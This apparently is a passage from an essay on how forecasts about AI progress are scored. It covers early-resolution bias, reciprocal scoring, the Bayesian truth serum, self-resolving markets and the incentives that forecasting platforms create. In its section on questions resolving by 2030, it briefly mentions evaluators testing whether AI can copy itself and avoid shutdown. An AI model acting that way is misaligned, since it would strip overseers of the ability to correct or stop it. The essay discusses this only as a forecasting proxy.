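| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 |
| World output in some year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15% | 3.8% by 2070 |

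Estimates of the chance of very advanced AI by 2070 range from over 50% to under 4%, depending on the definition. These estimates may be consistent, since the definitions describe different events. The last two answers also came from an unscored survey after the tournament, with more respondents. But some of the answers do conflict. In that survey, AI experts gave a 15% chance of the jump in output by 2070 and only 5% by 2100, even though a jump by 2070 would also count as a jump by 2100.

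If a question asks whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, organisers can look up his statement instead of arguing about definitions. But participants then have to forecast what Bostrom will say. Someone who is sure that AGI will exist by 2030, but expects Bostrom to use a stricter definition, should give a low probability. Bostrom was born in 1973, so the organisers would also need someone to stand in for him by the 2100 deadline.

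Relying on an institution can also cause problems. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) depended on a competition for conversational programs. Its five forecasters had a median date of July 2031, but the question closed as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. Traders on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* had to discuss in the comments which criteria to adopt because the market's creator had deleted their account.

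Fast progress can make a question impossible to score, because AI outgrows the test the question relies on. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was that AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human 24 hours. She gave about a 20% chance that the tasks AI could complete at that rate would be too long for METR to measure accurately. If organisers cancel a question because the models have outgrown the test, they remove a result that would have counted against people who expected slow progress. For some everyday tasks that would be expensive to test, such as organising a child's birthday party, Cotra planned to rely on the judgment of friends who follow AI closely.

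### Judges with a stake

AI Digest's questions about OpenAI's danger ratings depended on the company's own policy. In April 2025 OpenAI published a new version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which had only three risk categories and no longer included persuasion. The organisers therefore cancelled the question about persuasion, on which the median forecast had been 40%.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the change as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. A researcher at RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a wider social or regulatory matter. OpenAI very probably wasn't thinking about a forecasting contest, but rewriting a policy for other reasons could still make a forecast about its products impossible to score.

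After the rewrite, the organisers also had to decide how to resolve the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) said in May that they would treat this question as ambiguous too, because the new policy tracked the risk differently. In the final results that Epoch AI analysed, the question counted as a yes.

Both choices are defensible, but they give very different impressions of the entrants. On cybersecurity and model autonomy alone, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.14, which is better than a coin toss. Adding the weapons question raises the average to 0.26, which is slightly worse than a coin toss.

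A company can have even more direct control over how a market resolves. The market *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* pays out if OpenAI or an official representative announces by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI, so traders are forecasting whether OpenAI will make this announcement. OpenAI could make it to attract investors, or avoid it to keep regulators calm, without any change in its models.

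People who bet privately sometimes accept a judge with a stake in the outcome because they trust that person. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI has changed the world economy dramatically by the end of 2044, and Caplan decides whether it plausibly has, even though he would lose the bet if so. Caplan probably values his reputation for honest betting at more than $5,000. The same arrangement would be much riskier between an AI company and its critics.

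### Why the first answers favour fast timelines

Even when the wording is clear and the judge is fair, questions can resolve in a misleading order. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2040. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and the events that happen are equally likely to come in any of the 14 years, about 50 will happen, an average of three to four a year.

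By the end of 2028, about seven of the 100 events have happened. The other 93 can't resolve as "no" yet, because each still has 12 years left. Every settled question has therefore resolved as "yes", so the forecaster who said 50% seems to have been far too cautious, and a rival who said 90% for all 100 looks much better.

| | Settled by end of 2028 | Settled by end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Events that happened | 7 of 7 | 50 of 100 |
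| Average Brier score for saying 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average Brier score for saying 90% | 0.01 | 0.41 |

The rival stays ahead until the last day of 2040, when all the "no" answers arrive at once.

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) demonstrates the effect with a simulation of 100,000 events and a forecaster who knows their exact probabilities. The forecasts seem too low at every check until all the deadlines have passed. Lehmann then looked for the effect in 435,259 real forecasts from Metaculus, covering 2,018 events that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of these events had deadlines after that date. One was the Taliban capturing the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021.

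For a given forecast, including those 35 events raised the share of events that happened by 1.47 percentage points. Including them could only raise that share, because a question can settle early only if the event has happened. The shift was small, but the 35 events were just 1.7% of the sample. A much larger share of questions about when AI will reach some milestone have distant deadlines.

Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, including those that already have an answer. Metaculus corrects for the bias in its public track record. Organisers can discard less data by asking for a probability for each year. The forecaster in the example would then have given each event about a 7% chance by the end of 2028. All 100 events could be scored at that point, and the seven that had happened would match the forecast almost exactly.

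Applying the remedy to AI forecasts weakens some of the most striking evidence that forecasters were too cautious. LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and it did so in 2026. Checking their calibration fairly would mean waiting until the end of 2030 and including all the panel's other forecasts for that year, some of which will probably resolve as "no". XPT forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win Olympiad gold, so that question could appear among the 2025 results only because AI won early.

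But the bias can't explain the XPT's errors on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Those questions were about the score on a set date, so they would have resolved whether progress was fast or slow. The same is true of AI Digest's questions about benchmarks and revenue at the end of 2025. The XPT's forecasters did underestimate language models, but not every milestone that AI has reached early is further proof of that. People who expect human-level AI by 2030 will also look good for now, because most of the ways they could be wrong can't count against them until the deadline.

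Lehmann describes a result, from work with Hoga, that forecasters who care more about their scores in the next few years than about later ones have a reason to state a higher probability than they believe, because only a "yes" can be scored early. Dropping questions afterwards doesn't correct this, because the incentive has already changed the forecasts.

### "It almost happened" and "it will happen later"

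Even after a deadline passes, a forecaster can avoid changing their mind. Tetlock and colleagues call the two classic excuses the close-call counterfactual defence and the off-on-timing defence. Suppose an expert predicted that AI would automate most office work by 2027. In 2028, the expert could use the first defence by saying that it would have happened if not for a chip shortage, or the second by saying that it will happen a few years late.

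Either excuse may be true, but the expert should still change their beliefs after the miss. Suppose the expert had thought current methods were equally likely to keep improving quickly or to stall, and had put the chance of automation by the end of 2027 at 80% with quick improvement and 10% with a stall. Once the deadline passes without automation, Bayes' rule cuts the probability of quick improvement from 50% to 18%. An expert who says "it's just late" and still gives quick improvement a 50% chance hasn't taken the miss into account.

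Vague wording can leave a forecast with no clear probability or deadline to score. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on the context. "Advanced AI might destroy us" has no date, so another safe year never contradicts it, and "AI will turn out fine" can't be refuted while humanity survives. If an AI system nearly caused a disaster, one side could credit luck and the other the safeguards. A question about whether the disaster happened would resolve as "no" without settling that argument.

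One Manifold user tried to limit Yudkowsky's excuses with a question titled *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*. It is about whether he would publicly and unambiguously admit he was wrong within 24 months of most of the economy becoming automated. The question has no result if everyone dies in that time. The two-year limit is somewhat arbitrary. If Yudkowsky thought the fatal system was still to come, he could honestly refuse to admit an error in month 25, and a person protecting a motivated belief would give the same answer.

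Such a refusal is easier to judge if forecasters state in advance how much of the danger they expect in each period. Cotra complained that some people treat so-called doomers as if they had to predict that AI will kill everyone almost immediately, and then dismiss the concern when it doesn't. She published a 0.5% chance of losing control in 2026, so she can fairly say that her forecast implied a quiet year. She couldn't say that about a quiet 2027 if she had given a 40% chance for that year.

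## Scoring a forecast without an outcome

A year without the predicted event barely tests Cotra's forecast of 0.5%, and if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. Organisers who want to score such forecasts have to compare them with something other than the outcome. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues suggest testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgments about long-range scenarios. Organisers can also reward answers that turn out to be more common than forecasters predicted, settle a market's bets using its last forecast, or ask a panel to vote later on what happened. Another option is to use questions that resolve by 2030 as proxies.

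Most of these methods score a forecast against other people's opinions. That can work if people make different mistakes, but a motive that most of them share distorts those opinions too.

### Predicting another group's forecast

Under reciprocal scoring, organisers recruit forecasters with good records, split them into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

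Forecasters could also converge on a lazy answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody would gain by switching alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect to reach the same number by doing it themselves, they should do it too.

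Forecasters might also ignore something they know because the other team probably doesn't know it. Karger and colleagues think large teams make this unlikely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

To test the method, the researchers asked members of the public in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases in India, the oil price and the temperature in New York. After exclusions, there were 1,284 people in three randomly assigned groups, each with five $100 prizes. The prizes went to the most accurate forecasters in one group, to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters in another, and to people drawn at random in the third. The table shows the median person's error, first for their best guesses and then for the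 whole range of values they thought possible. Lower numbers are better, and the unit is the standard deviation of errors in the random-prize group.

| Prizes for | People | Error in best guess | Error across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random draw) | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Matching the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Matching the outcome (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

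Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring for the best guesses and slightly worse for the ranges. Both methods beat the random draw by a modest but statistically significant amount.

This experiment also provides the comparison missing from the Good Judgment tournament, because the researchers randomly decided whose accuracy would count. Everyone answered in one session, before any results came in, so feedback can't explain the improvement. Extra effort might explain it, since the median person in the two scored groups spent four to seven minutes longer on the survey. Few participants probably had a stake in the temperature in New York, so the experiment shows that scoring improves accuracy, but not that it reduces motivated belief.

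People can also be bad at guessing what a panel thinks. The superforecasters' median forecast for new COVID-19 cases in India on 30 June was about 75,000. The people competing to match them had a median of about 122,000, which was slightly further away than the median of people with no incentive to match them.

The XPT used a related method, in which participants gave their own forecasts and could earn bonuses for predicting other people's. An expert who put the chance of extinction through AI at 3% could keep that answer and still earn a bonus by predicting that the superforecasters' median would be 0.38%. The bonus rewards people for understanding the other side, but it gives them no direct reason to state their own beliefs honestly. As more questions resolve in 2030 and 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute will be able to check whether people who are good at predicting others' forecasts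 are also accurate about events.

Scores based on other forecasters are useful even when outcomes are available because, as *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points out, chance makes outcomes a noisy measure of skill. Someone who correctly gives an event a 20% chance gets a bad Brier score one time in five. Comparing their forecast with a skilled group's median produces a score that doesn't depend on that luck.

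### When both groups share a bias

Suppose everyone on two panels of 100 people works for an AI company and has the same motive as the engineer from earlier. They all believe there is a 40% chance that AI will outperform every human expert by 2029, although an impartial reading of the evidence gives 20%. One panellist rereads the evidence and lowers their estimate to 20%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the other panel's median, this panellist receives a penalty of 0.04 for reporting 20% and none for reporting 40%.

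Reciprocal scoring therefore penalises the panellist for dropping the bias. The penalty is exactly as large as the one the others would receive on average for keeping the bias under an ordinary Brier score, if the true chance is 20%.

A sizeable minority of unbiased people wouldn't help. If 45 of the 100 people on the other panel also came down to 20%, the average would fall to 31%, but the median would still be 40%. Using the median stops a few extreme answers from distorting the score, but it also means nobody gains by dropping a shared bias until about half of the other panel has dropped it.

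Karger and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They recommend panels of forecasters with strong records, so that nobody has a reason to expect a biased answer. But a strong record on elections and oil prices doesn't guarantee good judgment about AI, as the XPT's superforecasters showed. Choosing a panel without the motive in question would help more. The engineer would then have a reason to work out what an impartial reader would say, and might correctly write 20%. But the organisers could have got that number by asking the panel directly, and the engineer could still believe 40%.

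Karger and colleagues' other study shows that two groups can agree and still be wrong. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, with and without policies such as a federal mask mandate. Each forecaster's bonus depended on matching the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. But their combined median forecast for deaths that year was 280,000, while the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

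Nothing suggests that a motive caused these errors, since an honest group can easily miss a second wave or a new variant. But a forecaster who foresaw 379,000 deaths and knew that the other team was likely to say 280,000 would have expected a smaller bonus for reporting their real forecast. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, with an average difference of about 15%.

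### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, is meant to make people answer honestly even when they think they are in the minority. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. For a question with two answers, yes and no, the score is

ln(actual share ÷ predicted share) + w × [x ln(y/x) + (1 − x) ln((1 − y)/(1 − x))]

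The actual share is the proportion of people who gave the same answer as this person. The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that proportion (the nth root of the product of n people's predictions). In the brackets, x is the share of people who said yes and y is this person's prediction of x. The bracketed part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The positive number w sets how much the prediction counts.

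People score well if their answer is more common than the group predicted. Answering honestly helps their score because they can treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who likes an unusual film has reason to think it is more popular than people who dislike it would guess.

Suppose we ask a large group of experts whether the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 10%. They all know that either 60% or 20% of the group privately believes the answer is yes, and they consider the two equally likely. An expert who believes yes is more likely to belong to a group in which that belief is common. By Bayes' rule, this expert gives the 60% case a probability of three in four and predicts that 50% will say yes. An expert who believes no gives the 60% case a probability of one in three and predicts 33%. The table shows the scores for each answer if everyone else is honest,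 leaving out the part of the score for predictions.

| Answer given | Score if 60% say yes | Score if 20% say yes | Expected by someone who believes yes | Expected by someone who believes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of expert expect to score best by telling the truth, even though neither knows which answer is more common. Nobody has to wait until 2100 to score their answers.

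The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs, would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, and care only about their scores. AI forecasters don't fit this description well, since the two sides in the XPT started from different views of AI. The method can still help when its assumptions don't quite hold, and Karger and colleagues cite experiments in which people answered online surveys more honestly because of it.

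The method can't detect a motivated belief that the experts share. Suppose 20% of the experts would say yes after an impartial reading of the evidence, but a common motive raises this to 60%, and the experts make the same predictions as before. Those who say yes score 0.34, and those who resist the motive and say no score −0.34. If everyone knew about the motive and correctly predicted that 60% would say yes, both answers would score zero, so the method would no longer reward the bias but still wouldn't penalise it.

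A group can also remain dishonest under this scoring. If every employee of a company gives the loyal answer and predicts that everyone else will, they all score zero. When w is 1, zero is also the average score in a group where everyone is honest, so the employees as a group would gain nothing by switching to the truth.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts how likely it was that computers capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040. The experts also predicted the median answer in their own field, and their pay depended partly on how accurate these predictions were.

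| Field | Average prediction of the field's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting (7 people) | 30.4% | 15% |

The AI experts gave high answers much more often than they expected their peers to, so the truth serum would probably have given high answers better scores. Caviola and Saad suggest that one explanation is social or professional pressure against saying that digital minds may come soon. In that case the method would work as intended, by rewarding people for admitting a view that many of them privately held. But they also suggest that the survey may have attracted people with unusually short timelines, in which case high answers would score well only because of who had replied. The experts' pay depended on what they said about their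 peers, so they had no financial reason to be careful about their own estimates.

### A market settled by its last forecast

A prediction market can also pay people without waiting for an outcome. The simplest way would be to settle an ordinary market at its final price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) casts doubt on this method because the contracts would be worth only what later traders chose to pay, as in a financial bubble. It describes a market on whether scientific experiments would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the researchers settled the market at its final prices. But the market's accuracy is not evidence that this method works, because the traders had expected the real results to decide their winnings.

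*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a more careful design. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of ending, so nobody knows who will be last. If the organisers want about 40 people to compete for a score and 10 to receive a flat fee, they set this chance at 1 in 50.

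When the market ends, the last few people get the flat fee. The final forecast, r, decides everyone else's payment. Someone who moved the forecast from q to s receives

r ln(s/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − s)/(1 − q))

For example, someone who raises the forecast from 20% to 30% gains about 0.055 if the final forecast is 35%, but loses about 0.053 if it is 15%. Anyone who repeats the previous number scores zero, so a group that settles on one number to save effort gains nothing. This removes one of the temptations that Anna, Bob and Charlie faced.

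The flat fee prevents a subtler manipulation. People who know their forecast will influence the last one might exaggerate to pull it in their direction. The design scores them only if enough others come after them, so that the later forecasters' information outweighs any exaggeration. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, which means nobody can expect to gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest and trusts the earlier forecasts.

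The proof assumes that participants are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs, and each bring a separate piece of evidence. A shared motive breaks the last assumption. Suppose the forecast starts at 20%, and ten people in turn add no real information but each raise the odds by a fifth because they want the event to happen. Each new person mistakes the earlier increases for evidence. The odds grow from 1:4 to about 6.2:4, so the market's forecast roughly triples to 61%, although the same wish would have distorted each person's private estimate only slightly.

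The scoring would also penalize a person for correcting the bias. If one person moves the forecast from 40% to 20% and the market later returns to 40% and ends there, that person loses about 0.10, and whoever moved it back gains the same amount.

Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test their market in practice. They also say that earlier tests of methods that score people against their peers were limited and had mixed results.

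### Asking a panel later

A panel that votes after the event can consider what happened as well as other people's opinions. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's forecasters how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to cost no more than five times as much as a human doing the same work.

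The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of such a vote. If it happens this century, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The 2050 date leaves out the experts' 20% chance of no vote, so newspapers could easily misreport it as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. On the same assumption that a vote happens this century, the experts gave a 75% chance of one by 2065. Combining these medians and interpolating linearly between 2050 and 2065 gives an overall 50% chance by around 2057.

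Like the question about Bostrom, these are forecasts of when people will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it arrives. Sceptical panellists could easily deny that the definition has been met, because they need only one office job that AI still does badly. The institute also plans to run LEAP only until 2028, so somebody would have to decide who votes in 2050.

A vote could still expose a shared bias that reciprocal scoring would miss. If nearly all of today's panellists wanted to believe that AGI was far away, they could agree with one another in 2026 and still lose points when it arrived. The vote would expose this bias only if the evidence by then persuaded most of the voters. If the voters have built careers on being irreplaceable, their motive could distort the vote as it did the forecasts.

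People easily confuse a forecast of a vote with a forecast of events, as happened with the LEAP result that the institute had to correct. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress as the best match for 2030, not that rapid progress had a 23% chance.

Two readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the mistake and explained that the probability an expert gives to rapid progress can differ from the share of the panel the expert expects to choose it. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. The expert expects 95% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15%, or 23%. This expert would match the average answer but think rapid progress less than half as likely as the institute reported.

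The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the expert should give the expected share of 23%. If LEAP used the distance between the forecast and the result instead, the expert would do best to say 15%, because that is the most likely result.

The institute's researchers corrected the report but defended the question. They argued that anyone can count votes, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. They also thought it useful to have stubborn experts predict what their colleagues would say, whatever their own view.

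The correction fixed the description but couldn't show what respondents had meant. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably misread it too, since it came with more than three pages of scenarios. One critic suggested asking separately how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose it, and what share of the panel would recognise it if it happened. The first answer would remain unscored, but readers would know what the experts believed.

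### Questions that resolve by 2030

Organisers can avoid using opinions as the standard if they find short-term questions whose answers bear on the risk of catastrophe. In the study of sceptics and worried experts mentioned earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such questions by bringing together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. People in the effective altruism community, including staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, suggested the 11 worried experts.

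The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Afterwards, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of their disagreement. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. That fall wasn't all due to the sceptics' arguments, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

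Participants proposed questions, most of which would resolve by 2030, and estimated how each possible answer would change their view of the risk. The institute gives the example of a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still 25%, because anyone who expects to become less worried on average should lower their estimate now.

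One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Many sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would change their minds. Several years without such a finding would reassure the worried participants. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%.

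If each further question removed another 5% of the remaining gap, it would take about 13 questions to halve it. The real number is probably higher, because a model that can copy itself is also likely to do well on other tests, so later answers would add less. The worried group's best questions tended to be about research on making AI safe, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Many popular topics, such as AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, didn't usefully divide the two groups.

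These stand-ins make it easier to detect a shared motive than scores based on peers do. If everyone in one camp wants to believe that AI can't copy itself, a test showing that it can will lower all their scores, however closely they agree. But the score covers only the forecast about the test. No outcome can show how much the result should change anyone's estimate of catastrophe, so a motive can still influence that judgment.

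Forecasters could write that step down in advance, but a motive can influence what they write down too. In another of the institute's examples, a sceptic whose estimate is 1% says an event would raise it to 3.4%. A sceptic who didn't want to become more worried could have written down a smaller increase.

Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is mainly because a change of mind among people they trust would be a sign of important new evidence, though some may just follow their friends. Either way, if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, they could all keep a belief that each of them has started to doubt.

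## How forecasting platforms shape what people report

Forecasters can wait for their peers to change their minds first only if the platform shows them their peers' forecasts. Platforms also decide who takes part, how good forecasts are rewarded, and who judges the outcomes. These choices can lead people to misreport their beliefs even if they have no stake in AI.

| | Metaculus | Real-money markets | Invited panels (XPT, LEAP) | Public bets |
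|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone, plus hand-picked professionals | Anyone willing to risk money | Experts and superforecasters chosen by the organisers | Two people or sides who disagree |
| What they earn | Points, a leaderboard rank, sometimes cash | Trading profits | A fee, often with bonuses | The stakes, and publicity |
| Who sees their name | Users see a username and its record | Traders see an alias at most | Organisers; readers mostly see group results | Everyone |
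| Who writes the questions | Staff and users | Mostly the platform | The organisers | The bettors |
| Who resolves them | Staff | The platform or its dispute process | The organisers | One of the bettors, or a judge they agree on |

Question writers also have incentives. According to Asterisk (2026), about 90% of trading on Kalshi is sports betting, and Kalshi and Polymarket design their AI markets for bettors, not for people with decisions to make. In one Kalshi series, traders bet on which AI is best this week, and a public vote on chatbots settles the answer. The essay's author runs a competing company that sells AI forecasts, but it's hard to see what a regulator would learn from that question.

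### When only the top forecasters win

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, provided that a slightly better score always earns slightly more. Many contests reward only the people at the top of the ranking. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters competing for one prize on a single question. One believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other believes and reports 90%. If the first forecaster reports 80%, they win only when the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they report 95%, they win whenever it does happen, which they think has an 80% chance. Exaggerating makes their expected Brier score worse by 0.0225, but the prize depends only on who scores better.

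With more entrants, people may exaggerate in both directions. Suppose 100 people all believe 20% and compete for one prize, with ties broken at random. If everyone says 20%, each has a 1% chance of winning. A single person who says 19% instead wins outright if the event doesn't happen, so their chance rises to 80%. Others will then go lower, until so many people say 0% that saying 100% gives a better chance of winning. Once 80 people say 0% and 20 say 100%, each has a 1% chance and nobody gains by switching. The average answer is still 20%, although none of the 100 people has reported their real belief.

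An organiser who only wants a group forecast might therefore tolerate some gaming. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which the simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. But nobody could use those 100 answers to check whether an engineer's forecasts are biased in their employer's favour.

Some contestants choose their forecasts to improve their chance of placing near the top. In 2017 the data-science site Kaggle ran a contest to predict American college basketball games. The winner modelled both the games and competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

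Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and competes against 30 others on five questions with numerical answers. Answering honestly gave the forecaster a 13.5% chance of finishing in the top three, not much better than the 10% expected from luck alone. Distorting one answer raised the chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Distorting one answer helped much less when there were about ten questions. AI Digest's contest had about that many, but most of them depended on the same few companies' models, so good and bad luck were less likely to cancel out across questions.

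Competition also gives people a reason to keep what they know to themselves. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of Metaculus's ten highest-ranked forecasters had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster said they commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because sharing no longer seemed worthwhile.

### A lottery that rewards honesty

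Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest picks its winner without any randomness, honesty can't always be strictly the best strategy. They therefore propose a lottery. Each of the n entrants has a chance of winning of

1/n + (1/n) × (the others' average Brier score − the entrant's own Brier score)

In the example with two forecasters, the one who believes 80% now has a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 80% and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%. Honesty is only slightly better, and the winner is nearly random. With 100 entrants, even a perfect forecaster could have at most a 2% chance of winning.

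Their second design runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins, but the number needed can be very large. If one of 100 entrants had an average Brier score 0.1 better than everyone else's, a large advantage, that person would have a 1.1% chance of winning each lottery instead of 1%. They would need roughly 150,000 questions to have a 90% chance of finishing first. The proof that honesty is best also requires forecasters to see the questions as unrelated, which is unrealistic for AI benchmarks.

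### A formula that rewards early alarm

A platform's scoring formula can reward exaggeration even without prizes. In 2021 Sempere and Lawsen showed that the formula did so on Good Judgment Open, the public site from which Good Judgment recruits superforecasters. The site multiplied a forecaster's Brier score by the share of the time the question was open during which they had an active forecast.

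Suppose a forecasting question asks whether a leader will resign within a year. The leader has a 10% chance of resigning in the first two weeks and will otherwise stay all year. If the leader resigns, the question closes early and the forecasts from those two weeks determine the whole score. If not, they count for only two of the 52 weeks scored. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74% for the first two weeks and 0% afterward. Questions about whether an AI company will announce something by a deadline could create the same incentive.

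A highly ranked forecaster on another site described a similar calculation in a comment on whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law. The forecaster expected a lot of points if the answer was "yes". A "no" would probably take five years to arrive, and by then the forecaster wouldn't care. This is motivated reporting, but the motive was the platform's points rather than any interest in the lawsuit.

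### Choosing which questions to answer

On open platforms, people can skip the questions that would test them. Sempere and Lawsen prove that forecasters who want a low average Brier score should skip some questions even when they know the exact probability. For example, someone with an average of 0.16 should expect it to get worse if they answer any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%. Many of the most disputed questions about AI are in that range. The forecaster with a hundred good forecasts and three biased ones about their employer could also skip those three, and their record would show no sign of the bias.

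A platform that adds up points instead of averaging them encourages people to answer every question. Sempere and Lawsen, one of whom was among Metaculus's top 50 forecasters, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the crowd's forecast on every question. An expert who did this would rank well without having to reveal their own opinion.

High ranks can therefore be misleading. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one AI system came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in Metaculus's Spring 2026 Cup. But it also came 33rd out of the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

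### Names, aliases and loyalty

Publishing forecasters' names makes a bad score more embarrassing, but it also lets colleagues, investors and donors see who is loyal. In the earlier model, the exaggerating forecaster added five percentage points to the forecast when scoring was certain. If publishing the name doubles the weight the forecaster gives to the score but triples the benefit of a higher forecast, the exaggeration rises to 7.5 points. If both double, it stays at five.

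Publishing forecasters' names should help most with people whose income depends on being accurate, such as professional forecasters, and least with those whose income depends on a cause or a company. The finding that students graded their own essays more modestly when they were identifiable is only weak evidence for publishing names, because no one expected the students to be loyal to a camp. Surveys of economists could be more informative, since some print each forecaster's name and others don't, but economists who want publicity are more likely to join the ones that print names.

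An alias with a permanent record is a compromise, because it gives the forecaster a reputation to protect but hides that reputation from employers. But people can abandon an alias after a bad year and start again. Sempere and Lawsen also describe how someone could open extra accounts and fill them with bad forecasts to make their main account look better by comparison.

### The cost of waiting for a payout

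Traders who exaggerate in a real-money market lose money, which should discourage motivated reporting more than losing points does. But the market also ties up their money, which distorts prices much more over a decade than in the one-year contract described earlier. At 4% interest, a dollar in a savings account becomes $1.48 in ten years, so even a contract certain to pay a dollar then is worth only 68 cents today.

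A trader who gives an event a 50% chance of happening within ten years would find either side of the bet worthwhile only if it cost less than 34 cents. For the bet against, that means the price of "yes" must be above 66 cents. Between 34 and 66 cents, the trader does better by staying out. If the trader instead gave the event a 3% chance, they would pay at most 2 cents for "yes", but wouldn't bet against it until the price of "yes" passed 34 cents.

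A few enthusiasts could therefore keep the price of a long-range AI contract far above what most informed people believe. Traders can sell before the result is known, but then they are betting on what later traders will pay. In Asterisk's analysis, heavier trading went with better accuracy only in markets lasting at least 90 days. So the markets where more money seems to improve accuracy are also the ones that tie it up longest. Platforms could fix much of this by paying interest on the money they hold.

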